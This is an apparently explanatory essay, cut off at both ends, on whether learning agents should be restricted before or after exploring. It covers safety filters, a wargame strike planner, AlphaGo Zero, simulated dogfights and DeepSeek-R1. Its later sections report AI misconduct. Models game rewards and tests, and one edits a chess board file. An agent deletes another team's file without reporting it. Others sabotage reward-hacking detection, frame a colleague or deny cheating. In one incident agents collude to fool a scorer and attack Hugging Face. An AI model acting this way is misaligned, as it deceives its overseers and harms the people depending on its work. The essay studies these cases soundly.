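The biggest assumption is that the filter is perfect. The result no longer holds if the filter lets through some unsafe actions, which allows failures, or blocks some safe ones, which lowers the best reward an agent can reach. If the designers underestimate a vehicle's brakes, for example, an agent trained with their filter will never learn that it could safely go faster, however long it trains.

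Some filters are imperfect by design. A smallest-correction filter, for example, changes safe actions when it slows a vehicle that is still well inside the safe set. A switching filter meets the definition of a perfect filter if it uses the true maximal safe set and waits until the last moment to intervene.

The theorem also takes the failure set as given. If the designers of a network defender forbid it to take the mail server offline, the agent can reach J_safe and still lose to an attacker who hides on that server. If the designers forget to list a kind of harm, even a perfect filter will let the agent cause it. The theorem doesn't address either mistake, and the explore-first side worries about both because it doubts that people know in advance what to forbid.

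Training must also start inside the safe set, because no filter can save a vehicle that is already going too fast to stop before the wall. Finally, the surroundings and the reward must stay the same. That assumption is reasonable for a car and a wall, but much less so for a computer network whose attackers change their methods when a defence starts to work.

### Where the filter comes from

If the filter is perfect, restricting training does not reduce final performance, so performance is no longer an argument for exploring first. The dispute is then about whether people can build such a filter, or something close to it, before they understand the system. To do so, they need to know about the machine, its surroundings and the outcomes to avoid, but not about the agent.

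For a vehicle and a wall, school physics is enough to work out which states are safe. Oh and colleagues had no equations for their simulated car, so they used reinforcement learning to train the filter's fallback policy and its estimate of which states are safe. This took 2 million simulator steps, 13 to 20 times as many as the restricted learning that followed, which ran for 150,000 steps on one task and 100,000 on the other. The count of zero crashes covers only the task training, not the training of the filter. Designers have to build the filter only once, though, and can then train any number of agents behind it, as long as the surroundings and the failure set don't change.

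*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) went further and trained the filter and the agent together, on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk without entering areas reserved for people. The filter learns from a store of past experience that keeps old unsafe moments and near misses, so that it still recognizes danger after the agent has learned to avoid it. Without a filter, the robot stayed out of the protected areas in 80.4% of 4,096 test walks. With the filter, it stayed out in 99.95%, all but two, and kept 97% of its reward.

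That loss is small, but it isn't guaranteed to be. Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to their own method but note that their learned filter only approximates a perfect one, so the theorem doesn't cover the robot they would deploy. They also tested shoving the robot so hard that it may have no safe action left. The filter then picks the action it predicts will do least harm, and the robot falls away from the person. The robot stayed clear in 85% of those runs, against 22% without a filter, but lost about a third of its reward.

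Both projects combine the two positions. As part of making the restriction, the designers let a system run into trouble in simulation to find out what was dangerous. They then restricted learning of the task itself.

### Agents that fail without their filter

An agent trained with a filter may never learn to behave safely without it. To see how often this happens, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents in 2022 to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They combined four kinds of filter with five ways of training and two learning algorithms, and ran each of the 88 combinations with ten random seeds, which fix the chance events in a training run. Then they tested every agent with and without the filter.

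Some agents came to depend on the filter. The table gives average success rates at docking for one learning algorithm and one kind of filter, which switches to a backup controller whenever a quick simulation predicts trouble. In the rows marked "penalty", the agent lost a little reward each time the filter switched controllers.

| Task and training | Filter on | Filter off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two dimensions, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
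| Two dimensions, penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions, penalty | 89% | 92% |

The pendulum agents performed equally well either way. Even within one row of the table, only some of the ten agents depended on the filter, so dependence was partly due to chance. The penalty made dependence less likely but didn't rule it out.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism called action aliasing, which helps explain why a penalty is useful. Suppose a vehicle is 10 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, so it must brake at 5 m/s² to stop in time. If the agent proposes to accelerate at 5, to coast, or to brake at 4, the filter changes each action to braking at 5, and all three earn the same reward. The agent therefore can't learn from the reward that braking at 4 was nearly right.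 A penalty proportional to the size of the correction makes this learnable, because the corrections are 10, 5 and 1.

The kind of filter also mattered. Hamilton and colleagues got the most consistent results from switching filters whose designers had specified the safe set in advance. In two-dimensional docking, agents trained with such a filter and a penalty succeeded 88% of the time with the filter on and 89% with it off. Agents trained with smallest-correction filters first succeeded sooner but then needed more data to do well. The researchers attribute the switching filters' results to their waiting until the last moment to intervene, which lets the agent see more varied situations. This fits the theorem's requirement that a filter leave safe actions alone.

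One design seriously harmed training by having agents learn from the filter's corrected action as if they had chosen it themselves. In two-dimensional docking with the same switching filter, none of these agents docked successfully. They had copied the filter's emergency moves at the edge of the safe set and explored little else.

Across all of Hamilton and colleagues' experiments, the most reliable way to train used no filter, only a penalty for breaking a limit. They ranked the methods by how agents performed with the filter off, so the ranking is useful to someone who plans to remove the filter after training. It doesn't show that exploring first is better when the same filter stays on for good, as the theorem assumes. They also found that a well-designed reward usually mattered more than safe exploration.

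The same study is a reason to be careful with any comparison in this field. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to repeat published results, they found that some researchers had tuned the settings of their safe method but left the ordinary method at its defaults, or had given the safe agents easier starting positions. After Hamilton and colleagues corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. Oh and colleagues gave every method the same number of steps, but they chose the threshold for one of their two filters by trying several values and keeping the best.

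### Training behind the filter or adding it afterwards

An explore-first designer could let the agent learn freely and add the safety filter afterwards. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) compared this with training behind the filter from the start. A simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight while staying within a space 5% smaller than the figure, so it could not follow the path perfectly without leaving that space. The highest possible score was 250.

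| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Free, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filtered, light penalty for corrections | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filtered, medium penalty | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filtered, heavy penalty | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

The drones that had trained freely scored highest with no filter, because they could cut into forbidden space. With the filter on, they lost points by steering towards places it blocked. Drones trained behind the filter had already adapted to it. The best of them scored about 7% more than drones trained freely without a penalty, but less than 2% more than those trained freely with the best penalty, and scores within each group varied by about 14 points. The advantage in final performance is therefore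 small. The drones differed much more in how often they broke limits while learning.

The drones with light and medium penalties were useless without the filter. The heavy penalty removed most of that dependence but lowered scores by about 3 points. Even so, every kind of drone broke limits once the filter was off. Filtered training took five times as long per step but needed far fewer steps.

Each controller then flew a real drone five times on a task with a maximum score of 375. The best controller trained with the filter scored 316. The controller trained without the filter scored 264 with no penalty and 312 with a penalty.

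Zhang and colleagues found a larger gap on the circling-car task. When they trained the agent without the filter and added it afterwards, reward fell from 19.2 to 9.0, averaged over three runs that differed widely. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a paper on robots that play against each other, also uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that each policy learns strategies that don't trigger needless overrides. On this evidence, designers who know they will deploy a filter lose little by training with it, and may gain.

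These filters relied on good information, either a model of the drone or a great deal of simulated experience with robots. The case for exploring first is stronger when nobody yet knows which actions are safe.

### Planning air strikes in a wargame

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, November 2026) tested learning under that kind of ignorance. Its system, CONCORD, plans air strikes in Command: Modern Operations, a detailed commercial wargame. A learner is given the aircraft, the targets and the believed positions of the air defences, and chooses one complete plan. The plan sets whether and when a separate flight attacks the defences, which routes the aircraft take, which weapons they use, whether decoys go first, and how many defences may survive before the strike turns back. Of the 8,640 possible plans, 2,304 amount to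 standing down, meaning the strike aircraft stay out of the fight.

A mission breaks a limit if more than 10% of the crewed aircraft are lost, if a surviving aircraft returns with less than 15% of its fuel, or if a crewed aircraft enters closed airspace. Each scenario has only four or six crewed aircraft, so losing even one breaks the first limit. The reward is mainly for destroying targets and bringing aircraft home. Standing down earns about 0.34, since all the aircraft survive, and a good strike earns about 0.7.

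Seven learners each trained on 8,000 missions, spread evenly over five scenarios, and each training run was repeated with three seeds. Every trained policy then ran 200 new missions per scenario, for a total of 3,000 test missions per learner. A policy was acceptable if it broke a limit in no more than 5% of missions in each scenario.

One learner had no constraints. Five used earlier methods for constrained learning, including the Lagrangian method, which adjusts a penalty during training. The seventh, the researchers' own HardNet-PPO, can choose only from a certified set of plans. A plan enters the set if five separately trained neural networks all estimate its risk at 5% or less. At the start, only standing down is certified, and the set grows as the networks learn from missions.

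To learn about other plans the agent has to try some that it hasn't certified, and HardNet-PPO rations this. In each scenario, it may explore outside the set only while

violations so far < 0.05 × (missions so far + 1)

so a single violation closes exploration for about 20 missions. The last 2,000 training missions involve no such exploration and serve to check the networks' risk estimates.

The main results, for the plan each policy rates highest, were:

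| Learner | Mean reward | Test missions that broke a limit | Training missions that broke a limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconstrained | 0.686 | 44.2% | 34.5–54.1% |
| Lagrangian penalty | 0.581 | 0.4% | 11.5–17.7% |
| HardNet-PPO | 0.574 | 0.5% | 4.0–4.2% |
| Always stand down | 0.340 | 0% | no training |

The unconstrained learner earned the most reward and broke a limit in 44% of its test missions. That figure overstates the danger of unconstrained learning itself, because 1,000 of the learner's 1,325 violations were flights through closed airspace. The reward didn't include airspace closures, so the learner wasn't trained to avoid them. HardNet-PPO couldn't choose a strike route through closed airspace because the software checked each route against the map beforehand. The unconstrained learner's other 325 violations were lost aircraft, in about 11% of missions, even though the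 reward did include survival.

HardNet-PPO was the only learner whose measured violation rate stayed within 5% in every scenario and every run, both for its top-rated plan and for plans drawn at random from its policy. The Lagrangian learner matched it on top-rated plans but broke a limit in 5.8% of randomly drawn plans, compared with 0.6% for HardNet-PPO. That difference would matter in a planning tool that offers a commander several alternatives. Another constrained method met its 5% budget on average, with a rate of 3.4% in one run, but all of the violations in that run were in one scenario, where the rate was 17%.

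In the ten combinations of scenario and run where HardNet-PPO found a plan that worked, safety barely lowered its reward, which was 0.690 compared with 0.692 for the unconstrained learner. In one scenario with a closed border, taking the legal detour lowered the reward by about 0.035.

### Why the certified learner stood down

HardNet-PPO lost nearly all of its reward in two scenarios. In Basin Ridge, the target is a missile battery that can hit aircraft 148 km away, while the attackers' longest-range bomb reaches 111 km. In Narrow Sea, four jets have to cross 309 km of open water, near an air-defence frigate, to bomb a command bunker. In six runs, three per scenario, HardNet-PPO stood down four times, found a good plan once, and once certified a plan that was completely safe but destroyed nothing.

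Good plans existed in both. In three of its six runs, the unconstrained learner found one, and none of these plans broke a limit in 200 test missions. In the safe plan for Basin Ridge, the strike aircraft release glide bombs from the leftmost lane at low level, with no separate attack on the defences. In another run, the unconstrained learner used the same lane at high altitude while a separate flight attacked the defences, and it lost an aircraft in 192 of 200 missions. The safe plans are similar to deadly ones, so an agent that tries plans at random sees mostly disasters.

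The unconstrained learner went through those disasters. In the two Basin Ridge runs that ended well, its violation rate first climbed to around 70%. HardNet-PPO could not do this because the 5% limit allowed it only 60 violations in its 1,200 exploratory missions per scenario. If nine out of ten attempts go wrong, it reaches that limit after about 67 attempts. In one of the two Basin Ridge runs that ended in standing down, HardNet-PPO sent the strike 58 times, with 55 violations and three clean missions. In the other, it sent the strike 64 times, with 54 violations and ten clean missions. It takes at least 59 clean trials to show with 95% confidence that a plan is within the 5% limit.

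In the third Basin Ridge run, the same learner under the same ration happened to draw better plans early. It sent the strike in 301 times with 46 violations, certified the low-level plan, and then flew 397 strikes without a violation during the final check. The learner could still find the good plan under the restriction, but whether it did depended on chance.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. A perfect filter allows every safe action from the start, while HardNet-PPO began with a filter that allowed only standing down. It had to learn the rest from missions that went wrong, and the ration limited how many of those it could have. Bagci and colleagues hypothesize that the other constrained learners stood down for a similar reason.

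The result supports one claim of the explore-first side, that a tight limit on failures during training can keep a learner from finding an acceptable solution. But in the other three of its six runs on these scenarios, the unconstrained learner settled on plans that broke a limit in nearly every mission. In Narrow Sea, it did so because a route through closed airspace earned slightly more reward than the legal one. Three runs per learner in one simulator are a small sample, and 8,000 missions is a short training run for reinforcement learning.

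The ration was also a choice. Losing an aircraft in the wargame takes up only the three or four seconds needed to simulate a mission, so designers could allow far more failures there than on a real range. Bagci and colleagues suggest giving the learner more missions, or directing its exploration toward plans whose risk is uncertain instead of letting the current policy choose which plans to try.

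### Why a clean safety record is not enough

All three HardNet-PPO policies for Basin Ridge had no safety violations in 200 test missions. One destroyed its target and earned 0.716, while the other two stayed at home and earned 0.336.

An agent that always stands down can't break a limit, so it gets a perfect record whether or not a better plan exists. In the study, 14,567 test missions never launched the strike aircraft, and none of them broke a limit. More tests of this kind would only confirm that standing down is safe and would provide no evidence about the plans the agent never tried.

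Bagci and colleagues therefore distinguish between saying that no acceptable plan exists and saying that the learner hasn't certified one yet. They recommend reporting how often a system stands down, and what it achieves when it doesn't, alongside its violation rate. In Basin Ridge an acceptable plan did exist, and the unconstrained learner found it in two of its three runs, the Lagrangian learner in two and HardNet-PPO in one. The added figures would identify an agent that does nothing, as well as the Narrow Sea policy that flew all 200 missions safely without hitting a target. They can't show whether a better plan exists, which takes more exploration to find out.

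## What unconstrained learners discover

In Basin Ridge, the unconstrained learner found a safe plan more often than the certified learner. The argument for leaving learning unrestricted depends on bigger discoveries of the same kind.

### Go without human games

AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It had first learned to imitate strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues trained a new program, AlphaGo Zero, without human games. It started with the rules, played random moves at first, and received a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

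AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result. Before each move, a search uses the network to look through about 1,600 continuations, which gives a better set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first term penalises wrong forecasts, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. A better network makes the next search stronger, so the program can keep improving without a teacher.

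After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. After 40 days of training, a larger AlphaGo Zero network won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a successor to the version that defeated Lee. Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but was first trained on human games.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network only to imitate human experts. It predicted the experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse, which suggests that AlphaGo Zero had found a different way of playing. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, then dropped some for variations that were new to experts. It was late to learn ladders, a pattern that human beginners learn early.

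Go suits free learning unusually well because a computer can simulate the game exactly and the reward, winning, is the whole purpose of the game. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, cite this work as evidence that learning by action can find novel solutions. They add that such learning depends on well-specified rewards and interpretable actions, which are rare in natural settings. Even in Go, strong programs kept weaknesses that opponents later learned to exploit.

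AlphaGo Zero could also only place a stone, pass or resign. A language model at a computer terminal can take many more kinds of action. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to beat a chess engine that was too strong for them. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, never won fairly. It hacked its environment in 88% of runs, and in one case it edited the file that stored the board. AlphaGo Zero's designers left it free to find any strategy, but they restricted it to the moves of Go, none of which can edit a file, so it could not have cheated this way.

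### Head-on attacks in simulated dogfights

In August 2020 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters armed only with guns. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0.

Heron trained its agent by reinforcement learning, and the agent favoured head-on gun attacks. It flew straight at its opponent and fired just before the two aircraft passed. Air Force training rules forbid human pilots to do this, because a small misjudgement can cause a collision. A simulated collision harms no one, so the agent could practise the attack any number of times.

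In this case, a restriction hid some of the possible solutions from people. The case is weaker evidence that the tactic works, because the simulator gave the agent its opponent's exact position at every moment, which no sensor on a real fighter does.

DARPA then moved learned agents into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. The agents first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew it in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, including nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet. Safety pilots on board could take over at any time, and DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let an agent from the defence company Helsing fly a Gripen E fighter in long-range combat exercises, again with a pilot on board. Also in 2025, the US Air Force began flying two prototype uncrewed fighters, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, and by early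 2026 it was testing autonomy software on them. The agents in the X-62A and the Gripen had learned in simulation, and people then limited what the agents could do in the air.

### A language model that learned to reason by trial and error

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tested unrestricted reinforcement learning on a language model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), published in *Nature*, starts from the hypothesis that human-defined reasoning patterns may limit a model's exploration, and that unrestricted learning is better at producing new reasoning abilities.

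Developers usually train such a model in stages. It first learns to predict text, which gives a base model. It then imitates worked answers that people have written or approved, and reinforcement learning comes last. Guo and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and applied reinforcement learning directly to their base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. They named the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, each with its reasoning first and its final answer second. A program compared the final answer with the known solution, or ran the model's code on test cases. It gave one reward for being right and another for keeping to the format. Nothing scored the reasoning itself. Training then raised or lowered the probability of each answer according to its advantage:

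A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose all 16 answers keep to the format and 4 are right. Each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the right ones become more likely. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from that question.

Over 10,400 training steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it used words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" five to seven times as often, although nobody had shown it how to go back over its own work.

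Training still had some limits, including a small penalty for drifting far from a recent copy of the model and a cap on the length of answers. At around step 8,200 the researchers doubled the cap, and scores and answer length both jumped. The word "wait", which the model had used only occasionally, became much more common at about the same time. The cap, which the designers had set for practical reasons, seems to have been holding the reasoning back.

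The free learner's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single answer. This is unsurprising, since no reward depended on the reasoning being readable. But it is a problem for the explore-first approach, because reading a model's reasoning is one way to find out what it has learned.

To fix this, Guo and colleagues added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. They tested its effect on a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters against R1-Zero's 671 billion. Without the reward, the small model's reasoning mixed languages more and more. The reward kept its language consistent, left its mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered its coding scores. The restriction therefore did little harm to performance, though its effect could differ for a model the size of R1-Zero.

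The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, also started from the base model, but it was first trained to imitate thousands of examples of readable, human-style reasoning. Further rounds of reinforcement learning and imitation followed. The middle column below shows a version from before most of that later training.

| Test | R1-Zero | Early R1 | Finished R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 mathematics | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
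| Chinese olympiad mathematics (CNMO 2024) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| Competitive programming rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 2,029 |

The early version did much worse than R1-Zero at mathematics, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. Later training recovered most of the loss, and the finished model was far better at following instructions, though R1-Zero still scored higher on two of the tests. The models differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of human examples, but the results are consistent with the hypothesis that imitating people reduces performance in some subjects.

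### Whether the solutions were new

R1-Zero may have learned to solve problems that its base model could not. Or it may have learned to give reliably the answers that its base model already produced now and then. Researchers try to distinguish these by giving a model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

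A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises the chance per attempt to 80% is very useful, but it doesn't increase the number of problems the model can solve.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made existing solutions more likely and narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different result in *ProRL*, where they trained a small model for longer and on more varied tasks. The trained model solved some problems that its base model failed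 to solve no matter how many attempts it had.

DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero is closer to the first view. Guo and colleagues write that the base model had been trained on a lot of mathematics, code and reasoning, so it could already generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. The advantage formula also supports this view, since the model learns nothing from a question when all 16 of its answers are wrong. However, improvements can build on each other. A model that gets slightly better at easy questions may then be able to solve a hard one, and AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play through small improvements like these.

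If training mostly sharpens existing behaviour, designers can better anticipate what a learner will do by sampling the base model thousands of times and reading its rare answers before training makes them common. Sampling would not reveal a discovery that depends on a long chain of earlier ones.

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, put 13 copies of a coding assistant on a simulated island for 30 hours each. Each copy had a body to control and a notebook, but no task or reward. Some found an effective technique that the designers did not know their simulator allowed. When the agents were later given set tasks, such as building a tall tower, they generally did better than agents without the experience.

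What the agents found depended on chance, even when they had the same starting point. Twelve of the 13 wrote down a way of combining jumping and moving, and the other never got onto a raised platform. The agents also recorded mistakes in their notebooks, and performance improved when the researchers deleted one false belief. Free exploration can therefore leave an agent with wrong conclusions as well as useful ones, even without a reward to hack.

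### How reward hacking develops

Reward hacking starts with a gap between the reward and its purpose. The agent needs to find that gap only occasionally while exploring, because training then reinforces whatever earned the reward. Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds one time in ten, while a shortcut that the agent tries once in a thousand attempts always earns the reward. In a simplified model of learning, each round multiplies the probability of each approach by its average reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts grows tenfold each round, from about 1:1,000 at the start to 10:1 after four rounds. The agent then takes the shortcut about 91% of the time, although a reader of the earliest logs would have seen it in only one run in a thousand.

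A well-known case comes from a simulated game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI, which Baker and colleagues described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Hiders earned +1 at each step when no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and seekers earned the opposite. The agents could move boxes and ramps around, and lock them in place. Over hundreds of millions of games, their behaviour went through several stages:

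1. Hiders built shelters out of boxes.
2. Seekers pushed ramps against the shelters and climbed over the walls.
3. Hiders locked the ramps out of reach before the seekers could move.
4. Seekers climbed onto a box and rode it across the floor to the shelter.

The last of these exploited the physics engine, the part of the simulator that calculates how things move. The engine let agents push themselves along even when they were not standing on the floor, so a seeker on top of a box could hold onto it and move it along. Nobody had intended this, and a real box would not move that way. The hiders eventually responded by locking the boxes too.

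Hiders sometimes exploited another loophole by picking up a box and running away from the arena forever. The researchers stopped this with a penalty for going too far outside. Exploring before restricting worked here as its supporters hope, because the loophole appeared in a harmless simulation and people could then close it.

Current models find shortcuts in ordinary office work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files shared by several software teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This met the stated goal of freeing up space but not the unstated requirement that everyone else be able to keep working.

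### How learned cheating spreads

In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published evidence that an agent's cheating at programming exercises can be worse than a nuisance. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real exercises where the cheats worked. In one cheat, the program stops early and reports success, so it appears to pass tests it would have failed.

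Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on unrelated tests, in ways that training had not rewarded. It went along with requests from fictional criminals, for example. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model cheated just as much, but the spread to other behaviour fell by 75% to 90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues argue that a model normally associates cheating with being a bad actor more generally, and that permission breaks this association. The consequences of a discovery can therefore depend on what people tell the model about it.

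Outside Anthropic, it has been harder to get learned cheating to spread to other bad behaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. In one version, the instructions described the cheats and told the models not to use them, but under most training settings all four learned to cheat anyway. Their other behaviour did not consistently get worse. One model framed a colleague in 65% of runs of a test designed to tempt it, though its average rate of bad behaviour across all the tests was 12.8%. In another version, the largest model behaved better after training than before. Learned cheating clearly can spread, but how much probably depends on the model and the details of its training.

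Giving models permission to cheat also has drawbacks. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad examples, such as deliberately insecure code or obvious lies, with an instruction that made the behaviour acceptable. The models then passed standard tests, but the bad behaviour came back when the researchers gave them instructions that resembled the one from training, sometimes even when the new instruction meant the opposite. The effect was weaker, but did not vanish, when the models had learned from their own outputs or from examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic trains. These experiments used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, so they are only indirect evidence about reward hacking.

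Cheating can also pass from one agent to another without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of each other's submissions. When they knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Explore-first designers who let many agents learn together would have to remove a bad discovery from the shared record, because marking it as forbidden may not be enough.

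### Cheating rates in December 2026

On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It measures reward hacking as the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows nine of the 20 models. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 come from Faisal's report.

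| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

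These are rough estimates. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere between 1.2% and 7.8%, so small differences in the table mean little. The large differences are hard to dismiss, and they show that capable models need not cheat often. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and Faisal reports that all the Gemini 4 models stayed below 20%. We cannot tell from the rates how each developer achieved this, so we cannot use them to determine whether restrictions during training or corrections afterwards work better.

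A low cheating rate on one set of tests also doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

### Telling discoveries apart

In hide-and-seek, the same training process produced the box shelters, which delighted the researchers, and the box riding, which exploited a bug. Training makes whatever earned the reward more likely, and the reward contains only what people wrote down. A head-on gun attack could be a useful tactic in a war but an unacceptable risk in a training exercise, because people are less willing to risk a collision in an exercise. An agent cannot learn that from a score that leaves it out. People also can't separate good discoveries from bad ones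 by looking for high scores, since both kinds score well.

Designers can still rule out some harm in advance if they forbid the outcome instead of the method. The wargame's route check blocked every flight through closed airspace, even in plans that nobody had imagined. The penalty in hide-and-seek kept agents near the arena, whatever reason they had to leave. But this works only for outcomes that someone has thought of and a computer can detect. To protect the build cache, someone would have had to record which files other teams still needed.

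A general instruction not to exploit loopholes would take much less work, if agents followed it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in computer tasks so that software can detect their use automatically, then varies how much the instructions reveal about them. Researchers can use it to measure whether an instruction prevents exploits that its writer did not foresee. There is reason to doubt that agents would follow a general instruction, at least when training keeps rewarding the cheat, because models learned to cheat despite Golechha and colleagues' instructions.

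For everything else, people can judge a behaviour only after they see it, and it may not appear when they look. Dubiński and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation. The model gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions, but the rate was 25% when they told it to format its answers like computer code. Similarly, after a set of cybersecurity incidents involving its own products, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for those behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

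Seeing a bad discovery in simulation first is safe only if its effects stay inside the simulation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a test in July 2026 and worked together to fool its scorer, and 700 of them went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. Other discoveries never appear in simulation because they depend on quirks of real hardware.

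## How much of a solution space can be understood in simulation

The explore-first side wants "sufficient" simulation before anyone sets limits. Read literally, that could mean trying every policy in the solution space, which is possible for a very small problem. An agent that picks one of 4 actions in each of 10 situations has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 fixed policies, which always respond to a given situation in the same way. A simulator that tests a thousand policies a second would try them all in under 18 minutes.

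Even in a small simulation, there are too many possible sequences of actions to try them all. Lohn and colleagues describe the second CAGE challenge, a contest for autonomous cyber defenders with a network of 13 computers. Defenders had 158 possible actions, which included monitoring the network, cleaning infected machines and setting up decoys. There are 158¹⁰, or about 10²², possible sequences of ten actions. At a billion sequences a second, running them all would take about 300,000 years.

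The winning entry considered only 36 of the 158 actions. That leaves 36¹⁰ sequences, about 4 × 10¹⁵, which the same imaginary computer could run in six weeks. Restricting the actions made the space over two million times smaller, and the restricted agent still won. We can't tell from this whether any sequences using the other 122 actions would have been better.

These counts also leave out the surroundings. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, consider the simple case of a robot that parks cars. Customers could reasonably ask whether it will notice a child left in the back seat or a pet asleep under the car, and what it will do if somebody runs after it shouting. Any of these can happen together, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Thirty conditions that are each present or absent make about a billion combinations, and people may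 not think of all thirty.

But the counts also make the problem look larger than it is. Most of those policies are useless, many are indistinguishable in practice, and training never gets close to the great majority. Before releasing an agent, designers need to understand the policy they are releasing, which is much less work than understanding every policy the agent could have learned. They need to understand that wider range only if the agent will keep learning or they plan to retrain it.

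### What undecidability rules out

Some researchers argue that even the smaller job is impossible in principle. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) uses Turing's proof to establish a similar result about harm.

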